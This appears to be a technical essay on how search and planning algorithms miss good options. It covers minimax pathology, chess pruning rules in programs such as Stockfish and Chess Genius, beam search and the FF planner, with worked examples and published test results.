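A program that skips depths loses the information about good moves that the skipped searches would have provided, and it has less control over its time. Hyatt agreed with another programmer that searching 14 plies once and 12 plies three times is probably worse than searching 13 plies every time. Shawul noted that extensions would have to be at least two plies long to keep the same side moving last. Skipping depths also doesn't remove the bias, because a program that stops after two plies misses A whether or not it ran a one-ply search first.

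A program could instead average the values from two adjacent depths. Averaging two and three plies gives A a value of 2, B 0.5 and C −3, so the planner chooses A. But the three-ply search had already chosen A on its own, and averaging can bring back a mistake that the deeper search had corrected. If C had scored +6 after one ply instead of +3, its average over one and two plies would be +1, which beats B's 0.5, even though the two-ply search had found the reply that refutes C.

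### When deeper search chooses worse

In the early 1980s, Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered that searching deeper makes a planner choose worse in some games, a problem known as minimax pathology. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of game trees in which the choice becomes more and more random as the search deepens.

A small calculation shows where the extra errors come from. Suppose the static evaluation has only two values, win and loss, and is wrong for 10 per cent of positions, independently of one another. The planner is to move and has two moves. It can evaluate the current position directly, with a 10 per cent chance of error, or search one ply and take the better of the two results. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, worked out the second option for an error rate e:

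| True result of the two moves | Chance of error after one ply | With e = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both win | e² | 1% |
| One wins, one loses | e(1 − e) | 9% |
| Both lose | 1 − (1 − e)² | 19% |

Searching helps in the first two cases. In the third, one false win is enough to make a lost position look won, so searching nearly doubles the error. Every game that either side can win contains positions of this kind. Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that every interesting game has some local pathology, though the amount varies.

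With enough moves in each position, minimax pathology becomes an extreme form of the parity effect. Nau proved that in trees with random wins and losses at the bottom, it becomes almost certain as the search deepens that whoever moves last appears to have a forced win. He called this the last player theorem. All the planner's actions then look won at odd depths and lost at even depths, so the search gives no basis for choosing among them.

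Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared two artificial games with the same rules. Players take turns cutting a board into equal strips and keeping one, until a single square is left. The number on that square decides the winner. In the first game, called a P-game, the numbers on the squares are random and independent. In the second, called an N-game, nearby positions in the tree tend to have similar strength. The program evaluated a position by the share of its squares that favoured the side that had just moved.

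Nau measured how often the search preferred a winning move to a losing one in games with five strips per move and seven moves per game. Guessing would give a rate of 50 per cent. In P-games, the rate fell from 59.4 per cent at one ply to 53.8 per cent at five. In N-games, it rose from 96.9 to 99.8 per cent. Each figure comes from 3,200 simulated games.

In 2010 Nau and colleagues named three factors that make pathology more likely:

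- Each position has many legal moves.
- The evaluation has few distinct values.
- Neighbouring positions differ greatly in value.

The first two work together. Luštrek explains in *Pathology in heuristic search* that minimax eliminates the extreme values at each level, and does so faster when there are more moves to choose from. If the evaluation starts with only a few values, soon only two are left, and the search behaves as in the win-or-loss calculation.

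Chess has many legal moves, but it mostly lacks the other two factors. Chess evaluations have many possible scores, and neighbouring positions have similar values because a single move usually changes little. Luštrek also built a model with independent positions and found that continuous scores were enough to prevent pathology. Deeper in the tree, more positions are clearly won or lost, and an evaluation with ordinary random error seldom confuses the two.

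Some chess lines also end early, for example in checkmate, where the program can score the position exactly. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this effect by running one game program with two evaluations. Pathology appeared when the evaluation detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, and disappeared when it detected them at several levels.

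Deeper search can improve the choice of move even when it makes the scores less accurate. Sadikov and colleagues found this in the chess endgame of king and rook against king, using an evaluation with errors they had added. The search shifted the scores of all moves by about the same amount, so the moves kept their order. For the same reason, most scores that alternate between odd and even depths are harmless.

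Plaat writes that pathology is not frequent in practice, but it does occur in chess. Nau and colleagues checked chess endgames against databases of exact results and found that 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of positions were pathological, although deeper search was still better overall. They also found consistent pathology in a modified version of the African board game Kalah, with changes such as a fixed game length, when each position had enough moves. So if a deeper search changes a planner's choice, the new choice is usually better, but the change alone doesn't prove that the first search missed a better option.

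Zuckerman and colleagues tried to avoid the harmful parts of the tree by tracking the estimated error along with each score. Where searching would increase the error, their algorithm keeps the static evaluation. In P-games with two moves per position, it made over 20 per cent more correct decisions than minimax at a depth of seven plies. But it has to examine branches that alpha-beta would skip, a serious disadvantage in games with little pathology.

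Planners without an opponent have more trouble. *Thinking Too Much* describes pathology as a practical problem in pathfinding, and a study that Zuckerman and colleagues cite found some degree of it in over 90 per cent of the route-finding problems tested. Luštrek ran a real-time planner on maps from commercial computer games and found that pathology was common but not very strong. The planner searched d steps ahead and then took d steps before searching again, so a shallow search had more chances to correct its route. It also improved its estimates of the remaining distance as it went, and this learning worked best at smaller depths.

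## Pruning rules that guess which moves can be skipped

Forward pruning uses rules of thumb to skip some moves or cut their search short, so a program may miss a good move even if the move's advantage appears well within the stated search depth.

Strong chess programs of the 1980s mostly avoided this risk. That changed in the early 1990s, according to *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008), when null-move pruning let programs search more deeply with a small loss of tactical strength. Programs with forward pruning won every World Computer Chess Championship from 1992 until the time of that study. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, now consistently wins tournaments between programs, according to its developers. A 2025 copy of its search code contains all the chess pruning rules described below.

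### Null-move pruning

This rule assumes that having the move is never a disadvantage. Suppose the planner is to move with d plies left, and α and β are alpha-beta's two bounds, the scores that the planner and the opponent have already secured elsewhere. The program lets the planner pass and searches what follows to a reduced depth. If N is the score that this search returns, the program abandons the branch when

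N(d − 1 − R) ≥ β

The pass uses one ply, and R is the number of further plies the program saves. A planner that reaches β after giving up a turn should do at least as well with a real move, so the opponent would avoid the position. When the opponent is to move, the test is N ≤ α. A player may not pass when in check or immediately after the opponent has passed.

Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, says only that a real move will "most likely" reach beta too. The exception is zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move. For example, White, the planner, has a king on c6 and a pawn on d6, and Black has only a king on d8. White wins by pushing the pawn to d7. Black's only legal move is then king to e7, White's king goes to c7, and the pawn becomes a queen. If Black could pass instead, the game would be a draw, because White would have to move the king and either lose the pawn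 or stalemate Black.

Suppose the search has already scored another first move at +1, for the extra pawn. After the push to d7, it lets Black pass, gets a score of 0 and rejects the push, because 0 is less than 1. White plays the other move, which lets Black draw. A deeper search makes the same mistake, because after Black passes, White can't do better than a draw at any depth.

Such positions are rare in the middlegame but common when a side has only its king and pawns, so programs usually switch the rule off for that side. Stockfish does this too, so it would not let Black pass here. The precaution doesn't cover zugzwangs in which the side to move still has a piece.

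When the opponent passes, as in the example, the search can miss one of the planner's winning moves. When the planner passes, the search can overrate a position in which the planner is in zugzwang. The rule works the same way for both sides unless a programmer sets it differently for each, as the next section explains.

Null-move pruning also causes errors without zugzwang, because the search after the pass is shallow. In an eight-ply search of a position with a forced mate in four, the planner's mating moves come at plies 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the first move doesn't give check, the opponent may pass at ply 2, when seven plies are left. With R = 1, the search continues for five more plies, enough for the planner's three remaining moves. With R = 2 or R = 3, it continues for four or three plies, enough for only two planner moves. Unless the pass makes the mate quicker, the search then misses it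 and may reject the first move. If every planner move gives check, null-move pruning can't hide the mate, because the opponent can never pass.

### Verification search

A program can check the result of a pass by searching real moves before it abandons the branch. In David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's version, when the null-move search returns a score of at least β, the program reduces the remaining depth by one ply and searches the position's legal moves. If none of them reaches β, the pass was better than every real move, so the position is a zugzwang. The program then restores the ply and searches again.

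In the pawn endgame, the program would search Black's king move after the pass returned 0. It would find the new queen and go back to search the push to d7 at full depth. To limit the extra searching, the program verifies only once in any line, and further down that line it again accepts the result of a pass without checking.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu compared this method, with R = 3, to standard null-move pruning in their research program Genesis. They counted the positions it searched on 138 tactical exercises at a depth of ten plies. They also tested it on 434 positions with a mate in four, searched to eight plies, and 353 with a mate in five, searched to ten.

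| | Standard, R = 1 | Standard, R = 2 | Standard, R = 3 | Verified, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions searched on the exercises (billions) | 11.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Mates in four found, of 434 | 433 | 385 | 379 | 431 |
| Mates in five found, of 353 | 347 | 292 | 286 | 340 |

The mate results fit the calculation above. At these depths, R = 2 and R = 3 leave the planner the same number of moves after a pass, and they found nearly the same number of mates. R = 1 leaves one more move and found almost all the mates, but on the exercises it searched nearly six times as many positions as R = 2. Verification reduced the missed mates in four from 55 to 3, but took about two-thirds more work on the exercises than standard pruning at R = 3. In a 100-game match against standard pruning with R = 2, the verified version scored 68.5 points.

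Zugzwang probably accounts for little of this gain. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu had removed every position in which a side had only its king and pawns, where zugzwang is most common. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish developer Marco Costalba said verification search has almost nothing to do with zugzwang. Searching real moves at nearly full depth also finds threats that the search after the pass was too shallow to reach.

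Stockfish uses much larger reductions. In the 2025 code, the reduction with 15 plies left is between 10 and 16 plies, including the pass, and it grows with the side to move's static advantage over β. If the planner has just sacrificed a queen, the opponent is far ahead on material, so the search after the opponent's pass may cover only captures. The planner's sacrifices therefore tend to get the shallowest test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026), from a website that tests new versions of Stockfish and publishes the programmers' notes, describes a later change that made reductions more aggressive in "overwhelmingly favorable" positions. That version won slightly more games than it lost against its predecessor.

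Stockfish's 2025 code verifies a cut only when at least 16 plies are left. The verification search can expose a zugzwang, but it is as shallow as the search after the pass, so it has no extra depth for finding a long attack.

### Late move reductions

To help alpha-beta prune, programs sort the moves before searching them, putting captures that win material and moves that worked well in similar positions near the front. Late move reductions are based on the assumption that moves near the back are probably worse. The program searches the first move to full depth and later moves a few plies less deeply. If a later move scores above α, the program searches it again at full depth. Otherwise it keeps the shallow result.

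The second search protects the planner from choosing a move that only looks good at low depth. But the program never searches a move again if it fails the first test, so it can miss a good move that looks poor at low depth.

The earlier choice between winning a pawn immediately and preparing to win a bishop shows how this happens. The preparation needs quiet moves at plies 1 and 3, and the capture comes at ply 5. Ignoring quiescence search, a five-ply search without reductions scores the preparation +3 and prefers it to the pawn capture at +1. If the quiet first move comes late in the ordering and is searched two plies less deeply, the search stops at ply 3 and returns 0. This is below +1, so the program keeps the pawn capture. A seven-ply search would reach ply 5 despite the reduction, score the preparation above α and search it again at full depth.

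Reductions can also accumulate. If the second quiet move is also late in the move ordering at its position, it loses two more plies, and the program needs a nine-ply search to find the five-ply plan. A long series of quiet preparatory moves can lose depth at every step.

Sacrifices fail the test in a similar way. Suppose the planner gives up a rook at ply 1, the opponent takes it at ply 2, and a quiet move at ply 3 prepares a mate at ply 5 that the opponent can't prevent. A search reduced to three plies counts only the lost rook and returns −5. If any alternative scores 0, the program doesn't search the sacrifice more deeply. Plaat notes that harmless-looking moves can conceal deep attacks, which was the traditional reason for searching every move.

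In Stockfish, the reduction depends on much more than a move's place in the ordering. The 2025 code reduces a move less if it has a good record in the current search and more if it has a bad one. If the best move remembered from an earlier search is a capture, the code reduces each quiet alternative by a little over one additional ply, or a little over two when fewer than eight plies remain. In the bishop example, the early preference for the pawn capture would therefore make the quiet preparation harder to find. Stockfish can still find it, since other adjustments may offset the penalty and any score above α leads to a deeper search.

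### Futility pruning

Near the end of a line, a quiet move seldom improves the score by much. Futility pruning therefore skips a quiet move when even a generous allowance for improvement would not make it good enough. With the planner to move, static evaluation f and margin m, the condition is

f + m ≤ α

Suppose the position is level, so f = 0, and the planner has already found another line worth +4. The margin is one point for each ply left. The planner has a quiet knight move that attacks the opponent's queen and rook. The opponent can save only the queen, so the planner wins the rook two plies later, a gain of 5.

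| Plies left | f + m | What the program does | Knight move's score if searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Skips it | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Skips it | +5 |
| 5 | 5 | Searches it | +5 |

With one ply left, skipping the move does no harm, because the search would stop before the planner took the rook. With three plies left, the rule skips the move and the planner gets +4 instead of +5. With five plies left, the margin is large enough that the program searches the move.

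The result also depends on α. If the best other line were worth only +2, the program would have searched the knight move with three plies left as well. With both futility pruning and late move reductions, a planner that already has a good option is therefore more likely to miss a better one.

Programs can apply the same idea to a side that is far ahead. If the planner gives up a queen, its static score may be −9. With six plies left, adding a margin of one point per ply raises this only to −3. A planner that already has a line that scores 0 would abandon the sacrifice without examining a single reply. Unlike null-move pruning, this version doesn't run a shallow search to check for threats. Stockfish's 2025 code used it when fewer than 14 plies were left, with a comment that the depth condition is "important for mate finding".

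Stockfish also limits the number of moves it tries. With d plies left, it stops trying quiet moves once it has reached about

(3 + d²) / 2

moves in a position, or twice that number if the side to move has a better static evaluation than at its previous turn. With three plies left, the limits are 6 and 12. After a sacrifice, the planner's evaluation has usually fallen, so the lower limit applies just when it may need an unusual quiet move to continue the attack.

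Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026) reproduces the note for a change that stops Stockfish from pruning quiet moves in this way along the principal variation, the main line from the previous round of search. The program is therefore less likely to skip either side's alternatives within that line. If the best option starts with a different first move, Stockfish still applies the usual pruning to its continuation.

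### Beams and helpful actions

Planners without an opponent also discard options by guesswork. Beam search builds plans one step at a time and keeps only a fixed number of partial plans, called the beam width (b). As *Rectangle Search* (2023) describes it, the planner extends every plan in the beam by each possible action, ranks the resulting plans, which are all the same length, and keeps the best b. This limits memory and time, but when the planner discards a partial plan, it also loses every longer plan that could have been built from it.

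A wider beam generally makes such losses less likely, but it can also lead to a worse plan. In the following example, the planner ranks partial plans by estimated remaining cost, where lower is better.

| Partial plan | Estimated remaining cost | Total cost of the finished plan |
|---|---|---|
| A (one step) | 2 | |
| B (one step) | 3 | |
| A, then A1 | 2 | 6 |
| B, then B1 | 1 | 9 |
| B, then B2 | 1 | 9 |

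With a width of one, the planner keeps A and then A1, and finishes at a cost of 6. With a width of two, it also keeps B. At the next step, B1 and B2 have the lowest estimates, even though they lead to worse plans than A1. They push A1 out of the beam, and the planner finishes at a cost of 9.

*Rectangle Search* describes a remedy called monobead, which numbers the places in the beam. To fill the first place, the planner considers only plans that extend the one in the first place at the previous step. For the second, it adds the extensions of the plan that was in the second place, and so on. A1 then keeps the first place, and B1 takes the second. A wider beam keeps every solution that a narrower one would have found. *Beam Search* (2022) points out that a user can therefore choose the widest beam the computer can handle without risking worse results than a narrower one would give.

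The FF planner, described in *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001), uses knowledge about the task to decide which actions to try. It represents a state as a list of facts, and each action requires some facts, adds some and deletes others. FF estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the task, in which actions never delete facts, and counting the actions in the resulting plan.

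FF also uses the simplified plan to choose which actions to consider next. It calls an action helpful if the planner can take it now and it adds a fact that the simplified plan needs after its first step. While this pruning is on, FF considers only helpful actions. *The GRT Planning System* (2011), which describes a rival planner, attributes FF's good performance at a planning competition in 2000 partly to the fact that FF ignores most of the available actions.

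The method can miss an action that is necessary only because another action deletes something. Suppose a robot in room A must bring back a parcel from room B. The door between the rooms is open but locks behind the robot, and the key is in room A. In the simplified version, the door never locks and the robot is still in room A after it enters room B. The simplified plan is to enter room B, pick up the parcel and put it down in room A. Entering room B is the only helpful action. Taking the key isn't helpful, because the simplified plan never needs it.

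FF searches outwards from the current state until it finds one with a lower estimated distance to the goal. It then commits to the actions that lead there and starts again from the new state. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that without the pruning, this method always finds a solution if the task has no dead ends, meaning reachable states from which the goal cannot be reached. In the parcel example, entering room B without the key is a dead end. FF detects this, because even the simplified version has no way back, but it has no other helpful action to try. Without the pruning, the same search would have found an improvement after four steps: taking the key, entering room B, picking up the parcel and unlocking the door.

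When this search fails, FF turns the pruning off and starts again from the beginning with a complete search. The new search expands the states that it estimates are closest to the goal first, and eventually considers taking the key. Hoffmann and Nebel had first tried restarting the original search with random variations, but every attempt ran into the same problems, which is characteristic of a blind spot.

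The fallback guarantees only that FF finds a plan if one exists and FF has enough time and memory. If the pruned search finds an unnecessarily long plan, FF accepts it and never runs the complete search, which might have found a shorter one. Chess programs have a similar problem because they almost always have a legal move to play, so they seldom get a clear sign that the search has failed.

### What deeper search recovers

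If an option takes n plies to show its value and loses r plies to reductions, a search finds it at a depth of about n + r. More depth recovers the option as long as r grows more slowly than the depth. Stockfish bases its late move reductions on logarithms, which grow slowly. With eight plies left, its limit on the number of moves to search is at least 33, more than the typical chess position has. Futility pruning also applies only up to a maximum remaining depth, so a sufficiently long search will properly examine a move that a short search skips near its end.

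However, the same rules apply in the last few plies of every search, so searching deeper moves the blind spot for slow preparation further down the tree. A deeper search may find the five-ply preparation but miss one that takes eleven plies.

If a pruning rule doesn't take the remaining depth into account, searching deeper may never correct its mistakes. Examples are null-move pruning without verification in a zugzwang, a fixed list of candidate moves, a beam of fixed width, and FF's helpful actions without the fallback. The planner has to relax the rule itself. *Beam Search* cites a method by Zhang (1998) that weakens a beam search's pruning in stages until the search is complete. Stockfish avoids the problem at the root by exempting moves there from futility pruning and the limit on quiet moves. It may search a root move to a much smaller depth, but it doesn't discard it.

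Even when a program skips a move only temporarily, it can take a long time to find it. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) reproduces a test of Stockfish on 61 positions with a forced mate at most four plies away. Stockfish found every mate, but it had to search up to 24 plies deep and, in one case, through more than 15 million positions. Robert Nurnberg, who ran the test, then made the conditions for futility pruning and extensions depend on whether the program is looking for a mate. The average number of positions searched fell from 264,014 to 13,277.

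On a larger set of 6,554 positions, with a limit of one million searched positions each, the change increased the number of mates found from 3,202 to 3,700. But on an older set of 280 positions, with mates in 10 to 21 moves, the number fell from 165 to 128. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) records a smaller effect in the same directions from an earlier change to futility pruning. The number of mates found rose from 3,098 to 3,155 on the large set and fell from 150 to 141 on the old one. This is probably because less pruning leaves less of a fixed budget for searching deeply, which matters most for finding long mates.

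Neither change was meant to make Stockfish stronger, and neither made it measurably weaker in test matches of more than 100,000 games at the longer time limit. A program can therefore find several hundred more forced mates in a test set while its match results barely change, so match results alone are a poor way to detect such omissions.

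## Pruning the planner's own moves harder than the opponent's

Pruning rules usually apply equally to both sides, but a programmer can give each side its own settings. Parity pruning cuts heavily at plies 1, 3 and 5, where the planner moves, and lightly at plies 2, 4 and 6, where the opponent moves. The planner therefore examines most of the opponent's moves but only some of its own. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Parity Pruning* places the heavy cuts on even plies because it counts the root as ply 0.

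In a simple version, the planner considers only its own three best-looking moves but every legal reply:

```
value(position, ply, depth):
    if depth = 0: return static evaluation
    sort the legal moves, best-looking first
    if ply is odd:        (planner to move)
        keep only the first 3 moves
        return the highest value(next position, ply + 1, depth - 1)
    else:                 (opponent to move)
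        keep every move
        return the lowest value(next position, ply + 1, depth - 1)
```

The search starts at ply 1 and uses a quick estimate to pick the moves that look best. A less aggressive version would keep all the planner's moves but search the later ones less deeply than the opponent's.

### One move, two owners

Suppose the best move in a position is a quiet bishop retreat that traps a piece, but the quick estimate ranks it fifth. The scores below are from the point of view of the side to move. All other legal moves rank lower and are worth nothing.

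| Rank | Move | Quick estimate | Value after a full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capture a pawn | +1.0 | +1 |
| 2 | Centralise a knight | +0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | Move a rook to an open file | +0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | Advance a pawn | 0.0 | 0 |
| 5 | Retreat the bishop | −0.1 | +3 |

When the planner is to move, it keeps only the first three moves, scores the position +1 and captures the pawn, which gains 2 points less than the retreat would. When the opponent is to move in the same position, the planner keeps every move, finds the retreat and correctly scores the position −3 for itself. It will therefore avoid positions where the opponent has this retreat, but it has no reason to seek positions where it has the retreat itself.

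As with any fixed list of candidate moves, searching deeper doesn't help. Even if the programmer exempts ply 1 from the rule, the planner will discard the retreat at ply 3 or 5, so a first move that prepares the retreat will seem to achieve nothing.

Because the rule leaves out only the planner's own moves, it can lower a score but never raise it. If V(p) is the full minimax value of a position p and L(p) its value under the rule at the same depth, then

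L(p) ≤ V(p)

If only the planner's moves are pruned and the search returns +1, the planner can get at least +1 at that depth whatever the opponent does. Pruning both sides gives no such guarantee. The planner can still choose the wrong move, though, because the pruned search's value L falls further below the full search's value V for some moves than for others.

The planner can also overrate threats, because it may prune its own replies to them. Suppose that capturing a pawn lets the opponent attack the planner's queen, and the only move that saves the queen ranks fourth. The planner discards that move, scores the capture as losing a queen for a pawn, and leaves the pawn alone.

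### Czub's test of Chess Genius 5

The best-known example comes from Chess Genius, written by Richard Lang. Thorsten Czub, a long-time tester of chess programs, believed that Lang's programs had pruned their own moves harder than the opponent's since the Mephisto Amsterdam chess computer of 1985. His 1997 post, *Genius' asymmetric-search by example*, gave a position that other users could try.

The position comes from Anatoly Karpov's win with White against Veselin Topalov. Material is level, and White's key move, Rxe6, uses a rook to take a pawn that another pawn protects. If Black replies by attacking White's queen, the rook takes a second pawn, on g6, with check.

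Czub gave Genius this position with White to move. He then took back Black's last move, a rook move from f8 to c8, and gave Genius the earlier position with Black to move, which made Rxe6 the opponent's move. Genius reports two depths, the basic depth in plies and the depth it can reach in selected lines, which is 12 plies greater by default.

| | White to move | One ply earlier, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
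| Place of Rxe6 in the search | Planner's move, ply 1 | Opponent's move, ply 2 |
| Search to depth 8/20 | Changed its choice from Bxc6 to cxb5 | Found Rxe6 after 1 minute 23 seconds |
| Search to depth 9/21 | Tried Rxe6 after about 51 minutes, but kept cxb5 | Still chose Rc8, with the same score |
| Score for the planner | +0.60 | −1.15 |

Both searches ran on a 200 MHz K6 processor. Taking back a move should make Rxe6 harder to find, because the search uses its first ply to reach the position where White can play it. With Black to move, the eight-ply search had seven plies left after that ply and found Rxe6. With White to move, the nine-ply search still missed the point of the move.

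Genius did try Rxe6 at the root, as the 34th move it considered there, but according to Czub it pruned the moves that followed. In the line Genius printed with Black to move, White continues with the capture on g6, a queen check and the capture of a knight. If Genius were playing White, these moves would fall on plies 3, 5 and 7, counting Rxe6 as ply 1, and it would prune them heavily. When it plans for Black, they fall on plies 4, 6 and 8, where it would prune lightly.

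Czub warned correspondence players, who may analyse one move for hours, not to trust the first move of Genius's main line. He said the effect would persist even after 12 hours, but his test doesn't establish this because the run he described ended as the search to depth 10/22 began.

A single position also can't show how often Genius made such errors or how much they hurt its play. Czub chose this example to illustrate a view he had held for years. Pruning that treats both sides alike can occasionally give a similar result, because it depends on the scores the search has already found. With White to move, for instance, Rxe6 had to beat +0.60, while the search for Black used different bounds. The test is good evidence that Genius handled this position differently depending on which side it was playing, but Czub tested the program from outside and couldn't see which rule caused the difference.

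Don Dailey, another chess programmer, thought that Genius searched every move to the basic depth and treated the sides differently only in its extensions. Czub therefore repeated the test with the selective part of the search set to zero, and Genius still found Rxe6 sooner from one ply further back. The printed line also counts against Dailey's explanation, because it ends seven plies after Rxe6 begins, within the basic depth of nine. This isn't conclusive, since some of Black's other defences may take longer to refute.

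Czub eventually accepted three possible causes, alone or in combination: asymmetric pruning, asymmetric extensions and asymmetric evaluation.

### Scoring the two sides differently

An asymmetric evaluation weights some features more heavily for one side than for the other. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Asymmetric Evaluation*, programmers most often do this with king safety, passed pawns (those that no enemy pawn can stop) and mobility. The page describes Lang's programs as famous for asymmetry in both evaluation and pruning, with rules such as avoiding wild attacks of their own but guarding heavily against the opponent's.

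For king safety, the score could be

other terms + danger to the opponent's king − m × danger to the planner's king

where m is greater than 1. In a discussion that King (1999), in *Asymetric king safety*, started, Hyatt gave an example from his own experience. The opponent captures a piece on f6, and the program can recapture with a bishop or with the pawn on g7. The pawn capture breaks up the pawns in front of the program's king, but it also opens a file towards the opponent's king.

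Suppose the pawn capture raises the danger to the opponent's king by 0.6 and to the planner's own king by 0.5, while the bishop capture changes neither. With m = 1, the pawn capture gains 0.1 and the planner chooses it. With m = 1.5, the pawn capture loses 0.15 and the planner recaptures with the bishop. Hyatt found that this kind of scoring made a program passive, which he called "not bad" but not very interesting to watch.

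Parity pruning can also make a program passive, but it does so by skipping moves. In Hyatt's example, the planner examines both captures and rejects one because of how it scores the result, so searching every move wouldn't remove the bias. A program can have one asymmetry without the other. Hyatt said in Czub's discussion that his program Crafty had never searched the two sides differently, although it had previously scored king safety asymmetrically and still scored blocked pawns that way.

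Asymmetric evaluation could explain at least part of Czub's result. By Shannon's piece values, the line Genius printed leaves material level, because White gives up a rook for a knight and two pawns. The score of −1.15 must therefore come from other features or from moves beyond the printed line. Black's king has lost most of its cover. If Genius gave extra weight to danger to its own king, it would rate Rxe6 as stronger when playing Black than when playing White, even if it pruned both sides' moves alike.

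A common objection to asymmetric evaluation is that chess is a zero-sum game, so a position's score for one side should be the negative of its score for the other, whichever side the program is playing. Edmund, in *Asymmetries*, pointed out a practical problem that also affects asymmetric search. Programs store search results for reuse, but when a user steps through a game, the side to move at the root keeps changing, and results stored for one side are not valid for the other.

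### Looking for asymmetry across whole games

Javier Ros Padilla had already tried to measure asymmetry without access to a program's code. His note in the ICCA Journal (1994), *Estimating Asymmetry and Selectivity in Chess Programs*, followed a suggestion by Althöfer (1992), in *On Asymmetries in Chess Programs*. Ros Padilla observed computer games played at a fixed depth of N plies and recorded the principal variation at every move. He then had the positions analysed again at depth N − 1 and compared three moves in each:

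- the reply that the previous search had predicted, at ply 2 of its principal variation
- the best move according to the new search at depth N − 1
- the move the program actually played after a search at depth N

The search that predicted the reply treated the move as the opponent's and had N − 1 plies left to examine it. The new search has the same number of plies but treats the move as the planner's own. If the program handles both sides alike, the two moves should normally agree. The third move shows how often one more ply changes the program's choice, which helps to separate asymmetry from the effect of depth.

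This comparison uses every position in a game, so it depends much less on a well-chosen example than Czub's test does. But it can't separate the effects of pruning from those of evaluation, since both can change when the program switches sides. Two equally good moves can also produce a harmless disagreement. A paired test on positions with known answers, described in the section on measuring omissions, avoids this second problem.

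### Why a programmer might want this

To show that a plan works, a planner needs only one good move of its own at each step, but it needs an answer to every reply. Pruning one of several good moves therefore does little harm, while pruning one strong reply can ruin the plan. Larry Kaufman made a similar point in the discussion Edmund started, saying that as a human player he took more care not to miss an opponent's move than not to miss an opportunity.

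The argument is weaker when only one move works, particularly if it looks bad at first. In the bishop example, the planner had another move worth +1, so its mistake lost it 2 points. If every other move had been losing, the same rule could have made it lose the game. Elisabeth van Aaring, who was planning to try the method in her own program, guessed that Genius relaxed its pruning when its score dropped unexpectedly, but asked how it could tell that a score was unexpectedly low. Relaxing the pruning this way would help a planner in trouble, but a planner with a satisfactory move would still miss a better one.

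Parity pruning also reduces the number of positions to search, although alpha-beta already provides some of the same saving. If the planner keeps k moves in each position and the opponent keeps w, the reasoning behind Knuth and Moore's formula gives a minimum of

k^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

bottom positions at a depth of d plies. The results for positions with 35 legal moves are:

| Depth | Every move for both sides | Three planner moves, every reply | Three moves for both sides |
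|---|---|---|---|
| 6 plies | 85,749 | 42,901 | 53 |
| 7 plies | 1,543,499 | 42,955 | 107 |
| 8 plies | 3,001,249 | 1,500,705 | 161 |

Most of the remaining work goes into checking the opponent's replies. Under parity pruning, the seventh ply adds hardly any positions because the planner moves there, while the eighth multiplies the number by about 35. At even depths, the rule only halves the minimum number of positions alpha-beta must search with perfect move ordering, but real programs order moves imperfectly and can save more. Plain minimax would save the most, going from about 1.8 billion positions to 1.2 million at six plies. Van Aaring hoped, with a smiley, to gain four plies.

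Lang's record shows that a program with these asymmetries can be very strong. According to the International Computer Games Association's page *Chess Genius*, his programs held the world microcomputer title every year from 1984 to 1991 and again in 1993. In 1994 Chess Genius beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in a rapid match in London.

We can't tell from the record how much of this success came from the pruning. Lang's programs had other strengths, and Czub attributed part of their early lead to faster hardware. When he posted his test, Genius 5 running on a 200 MHz Pentium was still fifth on the Swedish rating list. But on a 90 MHz Pentium, versions 3, 4 and 5 were rated 2408, 2410 and 2431, with margins of error of more than 20 points each. Czub took this to mean that the program had stopped improving, while other participants thought it had made small gains.

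Some of them also noticed that Genius had trouble winning. Van Aaring wrote that a weak program could survive to move 50 against Genius, though it usually lost to a moderately stronger program before move 40. Peter Gillgasch, who knew how an early version of the program DarkThought had done against Genius, said it was easy to draw against Genius but hard to beat it. These impressions fit a planner that avoids threats better than it finds its own chances, but they are not controlled comparisons.

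Tord Romstad came closer to a controlled comparison with his program Marvin. He wrote separate search functions for odd and even plies so he could change one side's pruning without changing the evaluation. Heavy pruning at even plies and light pruning at odd ones gave Marvin a passive style like Genius's, but not Genius's strength. The reverse made its play more interesting but caused too many tactical oversights. Romstad then returned to an almost symmetric search. He didn't say where he started counting plies, but the results make sense if the even ones were Marvin's own moves. The results suggest that parity pruning can produce Genius's style without being the main source of its strength.

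Later programmers were also doubtful. In *(possible stupid question) asymmetrical search*, xr_a_y asked whether anyone had used the method successfully. Hyatt named Lang and said the method made a program less likely to blunder but also less likely to find wild tactical shots. He said it made sense when searches were shallow, but he wasn't sure it still did. Kaufman reported that every attempt to add asymmetry to the program Komodo had failed to help against equal opponents. He guessed that Komodo already got a similar benefit from treating different types of position in the search tree differently, but he wouldn't have been surprised if someone made asymmetry work.

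Michael Sherwin, replying to xr_a_y, suggested running two searches, one that prunes the planner's moves heavily and one that prunes the opponent's. He argued that if the scores are close, the position probably holds little danger, and if they are far apart, one side has something to worry about. The bound L(p) ≤ V(p) supports this. If each search prunes only one side's moves and both use the same depth and evaluation, the first score can't be above the full minimax value and the second can't be below it. In the bishop example, the first search returns +1 and the second +3. The gap means the planner may be missing something, so it can search the position again with all moves included.

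### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd can also recognise every danger and still fail to find a way through. In the freezing robot problem, the planner judges all its paths unsafe, so the robot stops. Suppose two people, each 0.6 metres wide, are walking side by side towards the robot in a corridor 2.4 metres wide, with gaps of 0.4 metres between them and on either side. The robot needs 0.7 metres, so it can't fit through any of the gaps.

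Uncertainty can make the problem worse. If the planner allows for each person to move up to half a metre to either side, the areas they might occupy cover the whole corridor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion, in which cautious predictions about everyone nearby combine to block every path.

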